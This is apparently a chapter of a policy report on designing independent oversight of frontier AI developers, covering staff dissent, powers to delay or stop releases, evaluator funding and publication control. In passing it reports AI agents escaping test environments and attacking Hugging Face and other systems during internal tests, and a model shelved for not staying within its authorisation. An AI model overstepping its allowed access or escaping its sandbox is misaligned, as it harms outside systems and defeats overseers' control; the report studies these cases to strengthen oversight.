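**Past dissenters.** The founder should use records and interviews with former staff to list everyone who formally opposed a release or raised a serious concern in the past three years. She can then compare their promotions, pay and departures with those of similar colleagues who raised nothing. If 15% of similar colleagues left and 6 of 20 dissenters did, the dissenters left at twice the usual rate. But even at the usual rate, a group of 20 would lose six or more people by chance about one time in fifteen. People also leave because they lost an argument they cared about, without anyone pushing them out. So she also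 needs to talk to the dissenters about why they left.

This list must include dismissals that the company explains in other ways. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In his case and the October 2026 cases, the main question is whether a confidentiality rule was the real reason. A reviewer can make progress on that question only by seeing how the company enforced the same rule against people who weren't critics.

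Former employees who are free to talk are among the few sources the company can't manage. The founder should therefore read its exit agreements, including old ones that may still bind people, and check whether they allow someone to speak to a regulator. A ban on revealing technical secrets is normal, but a ban on criticism, or a rule that lets the company take back shares from critics, would make her other evidence much less reliable, because the best witnesses would have a reason to keep quiet. Transformer reports that Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it later. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would drop terms of this kind.

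An oversight body can assess trust inside a developer by tracing how its leaders handled earlier warnings. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needs to move faster on security.

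In that case two people noticed a hazard and reported it, and the executives apparently understood it. A programme to encourage speaking up would have changed nothing, because the failure was in the executives' decision. Executives can reasonably reject a warning because the tests are safe enough, but the launch date given in their reply is not evidence of that.

After an accident, warnings that came true are easy to find and make any company look negligent, so the founder should also take a random sample of warnings that no accident followed. If leaders answered most of them on the merits and acted on some, two ignored emails might be an exception. She should check promises to safety staff in the same way. Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling much more capable future systems, complained that the team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the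 company's total.

When the survey contradicts the records, the records deserve more weight, because staff who have never tried to oppose a launch may sincerely say they could.

### What is known about each developer

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of the rest consists of companies' written promises, which Stelling and colleagues graded in December 2025.

| Developer | Public evidence about its norms | Main gaps |
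|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The 2023 staff revolt; departing staff's accounts of exit terms and broken promises; ignored warnings before July 2026; the October 2026 dismissals | What the three researchers allegedly did; whether other staff now keep quiet |
| Anthropic | A score of 90% for written promises on speaking up; the rule on what staff may tell METR; a researcher's public resignation over AI risk in September 2026 | How leaders handled past warnings; what happened to dissenters who stayed |
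| Google DeepMind | A governance score of 12% for written commitments | Treatment of dissenters, exit terms and past warnings |
| Meta | A governance score of 15% for written commitments | The same as for Google DeepMind |
| xAI | The release of Grok 4 without the model card in which it could have reported promised test results | The same as for Google DeepMind |

None of the five appears to have published a staff survey broken down by seniority, which makes it hard to rank the companies. OpenAI may have worse norms than the others, or it may have more former employees who are willing to talk and more reporters calling them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems, according to The New York Times, but there is no comparable public account of who had warned them. A lack of known dissenters at a company may mean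 that its staff are satisfied or that they are afraid to speak.

The six signatories of the White House accord have all agreed to have a committee of directors that receives safety reports. Surveying their staff about trust and cooperation before those committees begin work, then counting the decisions each committee changes over the next two years, would be the first direct test of how prior norms affect oversight at AI developers. Six companies are too few to separate the effect of trust from that of money or management, so the survey should also compare divisions within each company. A committee has the same powers over every division, so those powers could not explain why it gets candid reports from one and almost none from another.

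## Giving the body powers that the developer must obey

A founder has to decide an oversight body's powers before she recruits anyone, because any serious candidate will ask what happens when the developer refuses to comply. The possible powers range from giving advice to imposing fines, and each leaves the developer some way to carry on as before.

| Power | Who has it, or might get it | What the developer can still do |
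|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | Axon's ethics board, until 2022 | Ignore the advice, or never ask for it |
| Demanding a public answer | Meta's Oversight Board, for its recommendations | Publish a polite refusal |
| Delaying a release | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Keep using the model inside the company |
| Stopping training | The US government, under proposals to Congress | Dispute whether the order covers a particular training run |
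| Imposing fines | The European Commission | Treat the fine as a business expense |

### How much power to ask for

The power to advise is the easiest to grant because it needs no statute. Staff may also talk more freely to people who can't punish anyone. Advice can be enough when the body and the developer disagree only about facts. For example, if an adviser points out that the safety tests were all in English, the company probably wants to know.

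Advice is much weaker when the two sides agree on the facts but would not suffer equally from a mistake. Suppose that delaying a release by a month costs the company $100 million and gives its engineers a 50% chance of fixing a serious flaw, if there is one. An unfixed flaw would do $10 billion of damage. For society as a whole, the delay is worth it if the chance of a flaw is above

$100 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion) = 2%

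If the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay is worth it to the company only when the chance is above 20%. So if everyone puts the chance at 10%, an honest adviser will recommend the delay and an equally honest executive will refuse it. More discussion won't settle the disagreement, so someone needs the power to decide.

A duty to answer publicly gives the body slightly more power than advice alone. The developer must say by a fixed date whether it will follow a recommendation, and why, which lets journalists, investors and the company's own staff put pressure on it. But the recommendation has to be public too, and the body should not publish a detailed account of how to misuse a model. It could publish a short version and give the details only to the developer. Its recommendations should also be specific enough to refuse, because a company can welcome "a stronger testing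 culture" without doing anything.

A body with the power to delay releases needs a rule for what happens when it does nothing. Under an objection rule, a release goes ahead unless the body stops it, while under an approval rule, it waits until the body agrees. If a developer plans thirty releases a year and the body can properly review only ten, an objection rule would let twenty through unreviewed. An approval rule would hold up twenty or, more likely, push the members into reviewing all thirty badly. A founder could avoid both problems by requiring approval only for models above some level of capability. Delays can also harm the public, because a model that helps attackers find flaws in software can help defenders fix them.

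A power over releases cannot prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, set out the sequence from the company's disclosures. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. An overseer with power only over releases would have had no authority to intervene at any of these points, so a founder who wants a power to stop training should make it also cover testing and internal use.

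Stopping training leaves expensive chips and staff idle while competitors carry on. Developers can bear this for a few weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some training for two weeks after the attack, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August after putting new safety requirements in place. OpenAI set those requirements itself. When an outside body orders a stop, it should state what evidence would allow training to resume. Otherwise, the stop will probably end when people lose patience.

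The body also needs to be able to act quickly. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, which protects a developer from an official's mistake. But going to court takes time, and the agents needed only a weekend for their attack on Hugging Face.

Officials impose fines after a violation, so they can use them without understanding a model before its release. The size of the fine has to match what the developer gains by misbehaving. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would save $100 million by skipping the month's delay. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 1% of that saving. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, so even a one-in-ten chance of paying it has an expected cost of $150 million, more than the saving. This assumes managers weigh penalties by their expected cost, which the Australian nursing-home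 managers mostly did not do, though their fines were tiny.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives their lawyers a reason to advise them to promise less. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI published a second safety framework in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, and considers it a watered-down version of the older one. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new one says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Breaking the new one exposes OpenAI to California's penalties. A regulator with the power to fine companies this way should therefore set the minimum content of the promises itself.

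### Ethics boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in 2019, lasted a week. Google closed it after strong objections to some of its members, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). The council closed too soon to show whether Google would have followed its advice, though people often cite it as proof that advisory bodies fail.

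Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, is a better test case. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board operated for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

Axon halted the drone project as members of its old board resigned, so the resignations may have achieved what the board's advice could not. However, members can resign only once. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon's replacement council gives feedback on a limited number of products. The old board did not even have the right to hear about a product before the public did, which Axon could easily have granted. A founder who can secure only an advisory role for the body should at least insist on that right.

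Meta's Oversight Board has much more power, but only over small decisions. It hears disputes about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must take a post down or leave it up as the board decides. The board can only make recommendations on wider policies. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta has adopted in whole or in part.

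That is a far better record than Axon's or Google's. But it comes from the board's own count, and "in whole or in part" covers both complete and token changes of policy. The binding decisions are also cheap for Meta to obey, since restoring one post costs it almost nothing. Holding back a frontier model for a month could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so Meta's obedience is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey an expensive ruling.

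Part of the arrangement is still worth copying. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to accept bodies that publish their reasons and issue both binding decisions and recommendations, each with a public response. Published reasons let outsiders check whether the body treats similar cases alike. An AI body could have binding power over particular releases and make recommendations about the company's testing in general, where a rigid order from outsiders might do harm.

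### Whether OpenAI's committee has used its power

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 as an advisory group that would make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*, the committee also gained the power, along with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI dealt with safety concerns.

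The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. It is now a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI's agreements with the two states let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*), but OpenAI had now promised those powers to two state attorneys general, where before it had made only an internal commitment. The company has not published the contract that defines which "safety and security" decisions need the committee's approval.

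When O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, in May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its questions before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript.

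So the committee has used its power, though the public learned about it only through a lawsuit. It is not clear from the testimony which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked for short delays that suited everyone. Informal delays apparently happened more often than formal ones. If a model can't be released until the committee's questions are answered, the right to ask questions is a weak power to delay, and the committee can use it without accusing management of recklessness. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had a far stronger legal power, but its decision was reversed within a week.

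There is no public evidence that the committee was responsible for the best-known case, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. The CBS report does not mention the committee, and neither does OpenAI's account of the delays to the earlier GPT-6 Astra in August.

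Management may have held GPT-6.1 back on its own, the committee may have asked a question that led to the decision, or the committee may have ordered the delay. Even if management acted alone, it may have done so because it expected the committee to object. But an outsider can't credit the committee on that basis, because a company without one might have made the same choice to avoid another embarrassing incident.

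OpenAI told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face attack (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs in time to ask for the tests to stop.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard. It could partly fix this by publishing, each year, how many delays it requested and how long they were, late enough to protect product plans. Confidentiality is a weak objection, since Kolter has already given such a count in open court.

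### The nuclear industry's peer-review institute

The White House accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI both depend on companies' consent. Other industries have tried oversight by consent, with very different results.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American utilities that owned nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) explains that they took it seriously because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant in the country. Each company therefore had a direct interest in how the worst one behaved.

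The institute sent teams of engineers, some on loan from other utilities, to spend about two weeks at each plant and grade it. The heads of the utilities heard the grades at a closed annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant got a bad grade had to sit among peers who knew that his plant endangered theirs. The industry's insurer also considered the institute's judgement when setting premiums.

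Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign that a plant is running badly, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because every nuclear utility had joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission had tightened its own rules after the same accident.

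Rees' account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's leaders, and the company's top executives soon left. The institute could not close a plant itself. Rees argues that its influence depended on the Commission's power to do so, because executives knew they might have to deal with the Commission if they ignored their peers.

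Like the utilities, AI developers would all face regulation if one company's model caused a catastrophe. But the utilities mostly held local monopolies, so a plant manager in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to avoid a shutdown. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so they have a reason to hide both their safety failures and their better methods from an industry body. The planned Authority also has no regulator like the Commission to back it.

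### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its members had to adopt. But in the programme's early years, the association did not require outside inspectors to check whether members had adopted them, and it had no explicit penalties for members that failed to do so.

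Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on toxic emissions that about 3,600 chemical facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers already. After the programme started, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

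King and Lenox's explanation is that a weak programme attracts companies that want its good name without doing the work. Customers and officials can't tell which members are sincere, so the insincere ones benefit too. Members could also have lagged for other reasons, such as having older plants that are harder to clean up. But in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger accounted for firms choosing whether to join and got a worse result, estimating that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

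In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists examined nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, a finding the programme's critics rarely mention. It's odd for one programme to make pollution worse and accidents much rarer. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may therefore have applied the codes only where doing so benefited them.

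If that is right, a voluntary AI body could do well at preventing failures that embarrass or rob the developer, such as the theft of a model. It would do less about harms that fall on outsiders, which are the ones the public most needs an overseer to prevent. An example is the flaw that causes $10 billion of harm, of which the company pays only a tenth.

### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

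The nuclear and chemical cases differ in many ways besides the presence of a strong regulator. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel could better isolate the regulator's effect because they compared companies that made similar promises under different amounts of government attention. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) follows American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of the facilities that committed to doing so went on to comply better.

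Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to reform if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises reform to end a threat has what it wanted once the threat ends, whereas regular inspections continue after the promise. Facilities with a poor history of compliance were also less likely to keep their word.

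This evidence is observational. Regulators choose whom to inspect, and managers who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Still, a founder should be wary of promises that a developer makes in the weeks after a scandal, and should ask for regular inspection along with any promise she accepts. She should also expect self-policing to work worst at the developer with the worst record, so a voluntary scheme that covers five careful companies and one careless one may leave most of the danger in place.

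A developer that delays a model for safety also loses less if it knows that its rivals face the same checks. An industry body can offer this assurance only about its members, and the planned Standards Authority would probably start without Meta.

### The case for starting without a law

People who favour voluntary bodies usually argue first that they can move faster than legislation. Yoshino and Lemos point out that a law written for one generation of technology tends to arrive when companies are already working on the next. The planned Standards Authority could be running before Australia has passed a law for its regulator. Developers also employ most of the people who understand how the newest models fail.

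The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis makes the fullest argument in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He opposes a new federal regulator because it would answer to the president, and he thinks companies have already built most of what is needed. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, the EU's AI Act largely copied structures that firms had created. But companies can't supply an independent check that they did what they claim, so he proposes written standards and a corps of outside auditors.

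His model is accounting. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, which they ran as a club for a quarter of a century. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who had given up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

The history supports him on expertise, since the profession wrote usable standards without a government drafting them, but it doesn't support doing without legal power. By Gadinis' own account, the club reformed because the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules until it did. Governments made the standards compulsory for companies. The nuclear institute also needed a regulator's backing, as does FINRA, the model for the planned Authority.

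If a purely private body made up of competitors can stop a member's release, it can also use safety as an excuse to keep a rival off the market. Aidan Gomez of Cohere was worried about this when he called the dominant labs a cartel. A right of appeal to a court or a public agency would reduce this risk.

A founder can start quickly, without waiting for a complete law. An industry body can begin by testing models and writing standards, as long as its charter specifies which rulings members must obey and lets it report refusals to a public authority. Existing laws and agreements can then back its rulings. OpenAI's committee got part of its authority from two state attorneys general, who used their leverage over a corporate restructuring. California could similarly require developers' frameworks to meet an industry standard, so that ignoring the standard would carry the state's penalties, although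 a large developer might still prefer to pay $1 million per violation.

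## Making the body independent in appointments, funding and reporting

A developer that has to obey an oversight body can still try to control it by choosing its members, paying the evaluators they rely on, editing their reports or offering them other business. The founder should set rules on these matters in the charter before the first dispute, because once a launch is at stake, each side will know which rules favor it.

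### Appointment and dismissal

The political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used the statutes of public regulators to score their formal independence, based on provisions such as how long the head serves and who can dismiss the head. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) compares these scores with independence in practice, which they inferred from the careers of agency heads, such as whether heads left when the government changed. Regulators with more legal protection tended to be more independent in practice, as did regulators in countries with a stronger rule of law and those in countries where more political actors could block a change of policy.

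A well-written statute probably helps make the body independent, though less reliably where governments ignore the law. How long agency heads stay in office is a flawed measure of independence, because a head who always does what the minister wants may also stay for years.

In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), Koop and Hanretty used outside experts' ratings of competition authorities to test whether independence also leads to better decisions. Authorities with more formal independence got better ratings, and having to answer to politicians did not seem to lower them. A founder can therefore require annual reports to parliament without expecting the regulator's decisions to get worse. But the ratings partly reflect reputation, and a country that protects its regulators may also pay and staff them well, which could explain some of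 the difference.

Both studies are about independence from politicians. An AI regulator free from ministers' control could still favour developers if its staff hope to work for them, as the Australian nursing-home research suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

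Staggered terms make it slower to replace all of a body's members. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a hostile minister or chief executive needs three years to replace a majority. This works only if nobody can dismiss members early without a good reason. The charter should list the acceptable reasons, such as serious misconduct, and require whoever dismisses a member to state publicly which one applies.

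An internal safety committee needs protection against removal even more, since the full board usually appoints its members and can remove them. Directors who want to release a model could replace the committee's chair the week she objects. The charter could delay any removal for 60 days, so that the committee can finish its review, and require the company to notify a public authority.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

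Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust tries to solve the appointment problem by letting people with no financial stake in the company choose directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the number of directors the Trust chooses would grow in stages from one out of five to three. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their own successors.

A majority of directors can do things that an adviser can't, including replacing the chief executive. The Trust can also use its power early, by choosing directors who already take AI risk seriously. But directors have their own legal duties to the company and don't take orders from whoever appointed them.

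The trustees are only partly protected. They elect each other to one-year terms, so a majority could drop a difficult colleague when her term ends. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some provision of this kind is reasonable, because trustees can make mistakes and nobody else elects them. But it makes the Trust weakest when shareholders are united, for instance when a delay would cost all of them a lot of money.

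In 2024 the Trust appointed Jay Kreps, who ran a software company, and in 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Their experience may help them question management, but outsiders can't tell from their backgrounds whether they would postpone a valuable product. Outsiders would learn more from a record of decisions on which the Trust's directors outvoted management. The founder of a similar body could require the company to publish such a record after a delay.

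The Trust decides who sits on the board, but the directors still need reliable findings about the models. They may get those from evaluators the company has hired. The best evidence on what happens when a company hires its own inspector comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The system had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed qualified members, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

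Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the regulator, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

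The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half of the plants at random and made four changes for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the pollution readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
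4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
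|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while repeat checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance across all pollutants by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system still reported too many readings just below the limit, so the reform did not stop all the cheating.

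Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Their reporting depended on who hired and checked them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Choosing an AI developer's evaluator for its character and reputation may therefore not be enough to get honest reports.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though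 the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. Honest reports reduced pollution where plants expected the regulator to act on them, and the regulator punished extreme violations most harshly. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

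The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one achieved. A founder who copies only the central fund has no experimental evidence that it will work. The study does offer weaker evidence about two other parts, accuracy-based pay and rechecks. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors under the ordinary system also became more accurate after someone rechecked one of their plants.

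Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the audit reform depend on each other. A plant can still look for a lenient auditor if auditors aren't assigned at random, and an auditor can take the higher fee and skip the work, or accept a bribe, if no one rechecks the results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much repeat checks depend on penalties. Suppose a favourable report would earn an AI evaluator $2 million in further work. A second team repeats a fifth of its tests and would recognise a false result four times in five, so a false report has a 16% chance of discovery. To make lying unprofitable on average, discovery has to cost the evaluator more than

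$2 million ÷ 0.16 = $12.5 million

Losing its licence might cost an evaluator that much, but a warning letter would not.

Pollution is easier to check than AI safety. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two teams searching a model for deception may reasonably choose different tests and reach different conclusions. Evaluators who are paid for agreeing with each other could also learn to run the same obvious tests. A second team should repeat the parts of an AI evaluation that have a definite answer, such as whether the first team ran the tests it described and counted the failures correctly.

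Random assignments would also need to last longer than a year. An evaluator may spend months learning how a developer trains its models, and assigning a new one every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial auditing. A public authority could assign an evaluator for three years, for example, and the developer would have no say in choosing the next one.

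### Who pays embedded evaluators

So far, AI audits have usually been arranged much like Gujarat's audits before the reform. Under the Illinois audit law, frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will commission the audits themselves and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer that commissions its own audit probably also chooses the auditor. Illinois could keep the audit requirement and reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors from an approved list.

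Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

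According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

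On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They said frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, that it should have no other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to break the second condition, unless the joint business is too small to count as "significant", which the letter's quoted terms don't define. Even an honest evaluator at Faculty would know that a damning report could cause colleagues elsewhere in Accenture to lose sales.

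Accenture's size is also an advantage, because it would survive losing a client, while a small evaluator with only one client may have to close. Accenture also plans to do similar work for other developers, and it might lose that business if it became known for hiding problems. Concern for reputation did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, but their clients wanted leniency, and it isn't clear yet whether AI developers will want it too.

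Evidence from finance suggests that a rater's other business can affect its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The letter's third condition also needs careful wording. A contract can fix the evaluator's fee regardless of its findings, but the evaluator's future income still depends on them if the developer can decline to renew after an unfavorable report. To avoid this, the contract could run for several years, with someone other than the developer deciding on renewal.

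An offer to buy the evaluator could have a similar effect. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's owners deserve credit for refusing, but an oversight body shouldn't have to rely on its evaluators turning down that much money. It could ban AI companies from buying their evaluators until some years after an evaluation ends.

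METR avoids part of the problem by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and in September Anthropic was discussing embedded work that METR would fund itself. Critics, including David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors and friendships can also influence an evaluator, so it should disclose them along with its income.

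Refusing payment also limits how much work METR can do, since it has to find donors for every investigation. A pooled fund would be easier to expand. Developers could pay a compulsory levy based on revenue, and a separate body could choose evaluators and pay them from the fund. No developer could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment. If the developers ran the fund together, they might still prefer lenient evaluators, so the people who assign evaluators should not answer to them.

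Brundage and colleagues propose another check, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since 2002. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain from a larger market for audits, although the proposal would also make it easier to punish such organizations.

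### Who can edit or block a report

A developer has good reasons to keep some findings out of a public report, such as a way to steal a model or a valuable training method. But the training method may also explain why a model is dangerous, so a company that truthfully calls a passage a trade secret may also want it removed because it reveals the danger.

In September, Amodei promised that external evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports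 from new ones. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could block the first reports of an evaluator it also pays.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The table compares terms from METR (2026), Tom's Guide and Mowshowitz.

| Evaluation | Limit on publication |
|---|---|
| METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
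| METR's test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text |
| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce's work at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

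Apollo's terms are better than METR's June terms because Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. But two other terms give OpenAI more control. The redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers have to trust Apollo. Apollo also can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

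Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the records are incomplete, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep a true allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it.

OpenAI often also approves the individual members of assessors' teams, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Approving individuals for security reasons is normal when they will see secrets. But a developer could also use this power to exclude its best-informed critics, so it should have to explain any rejection to someone who can overrule it.

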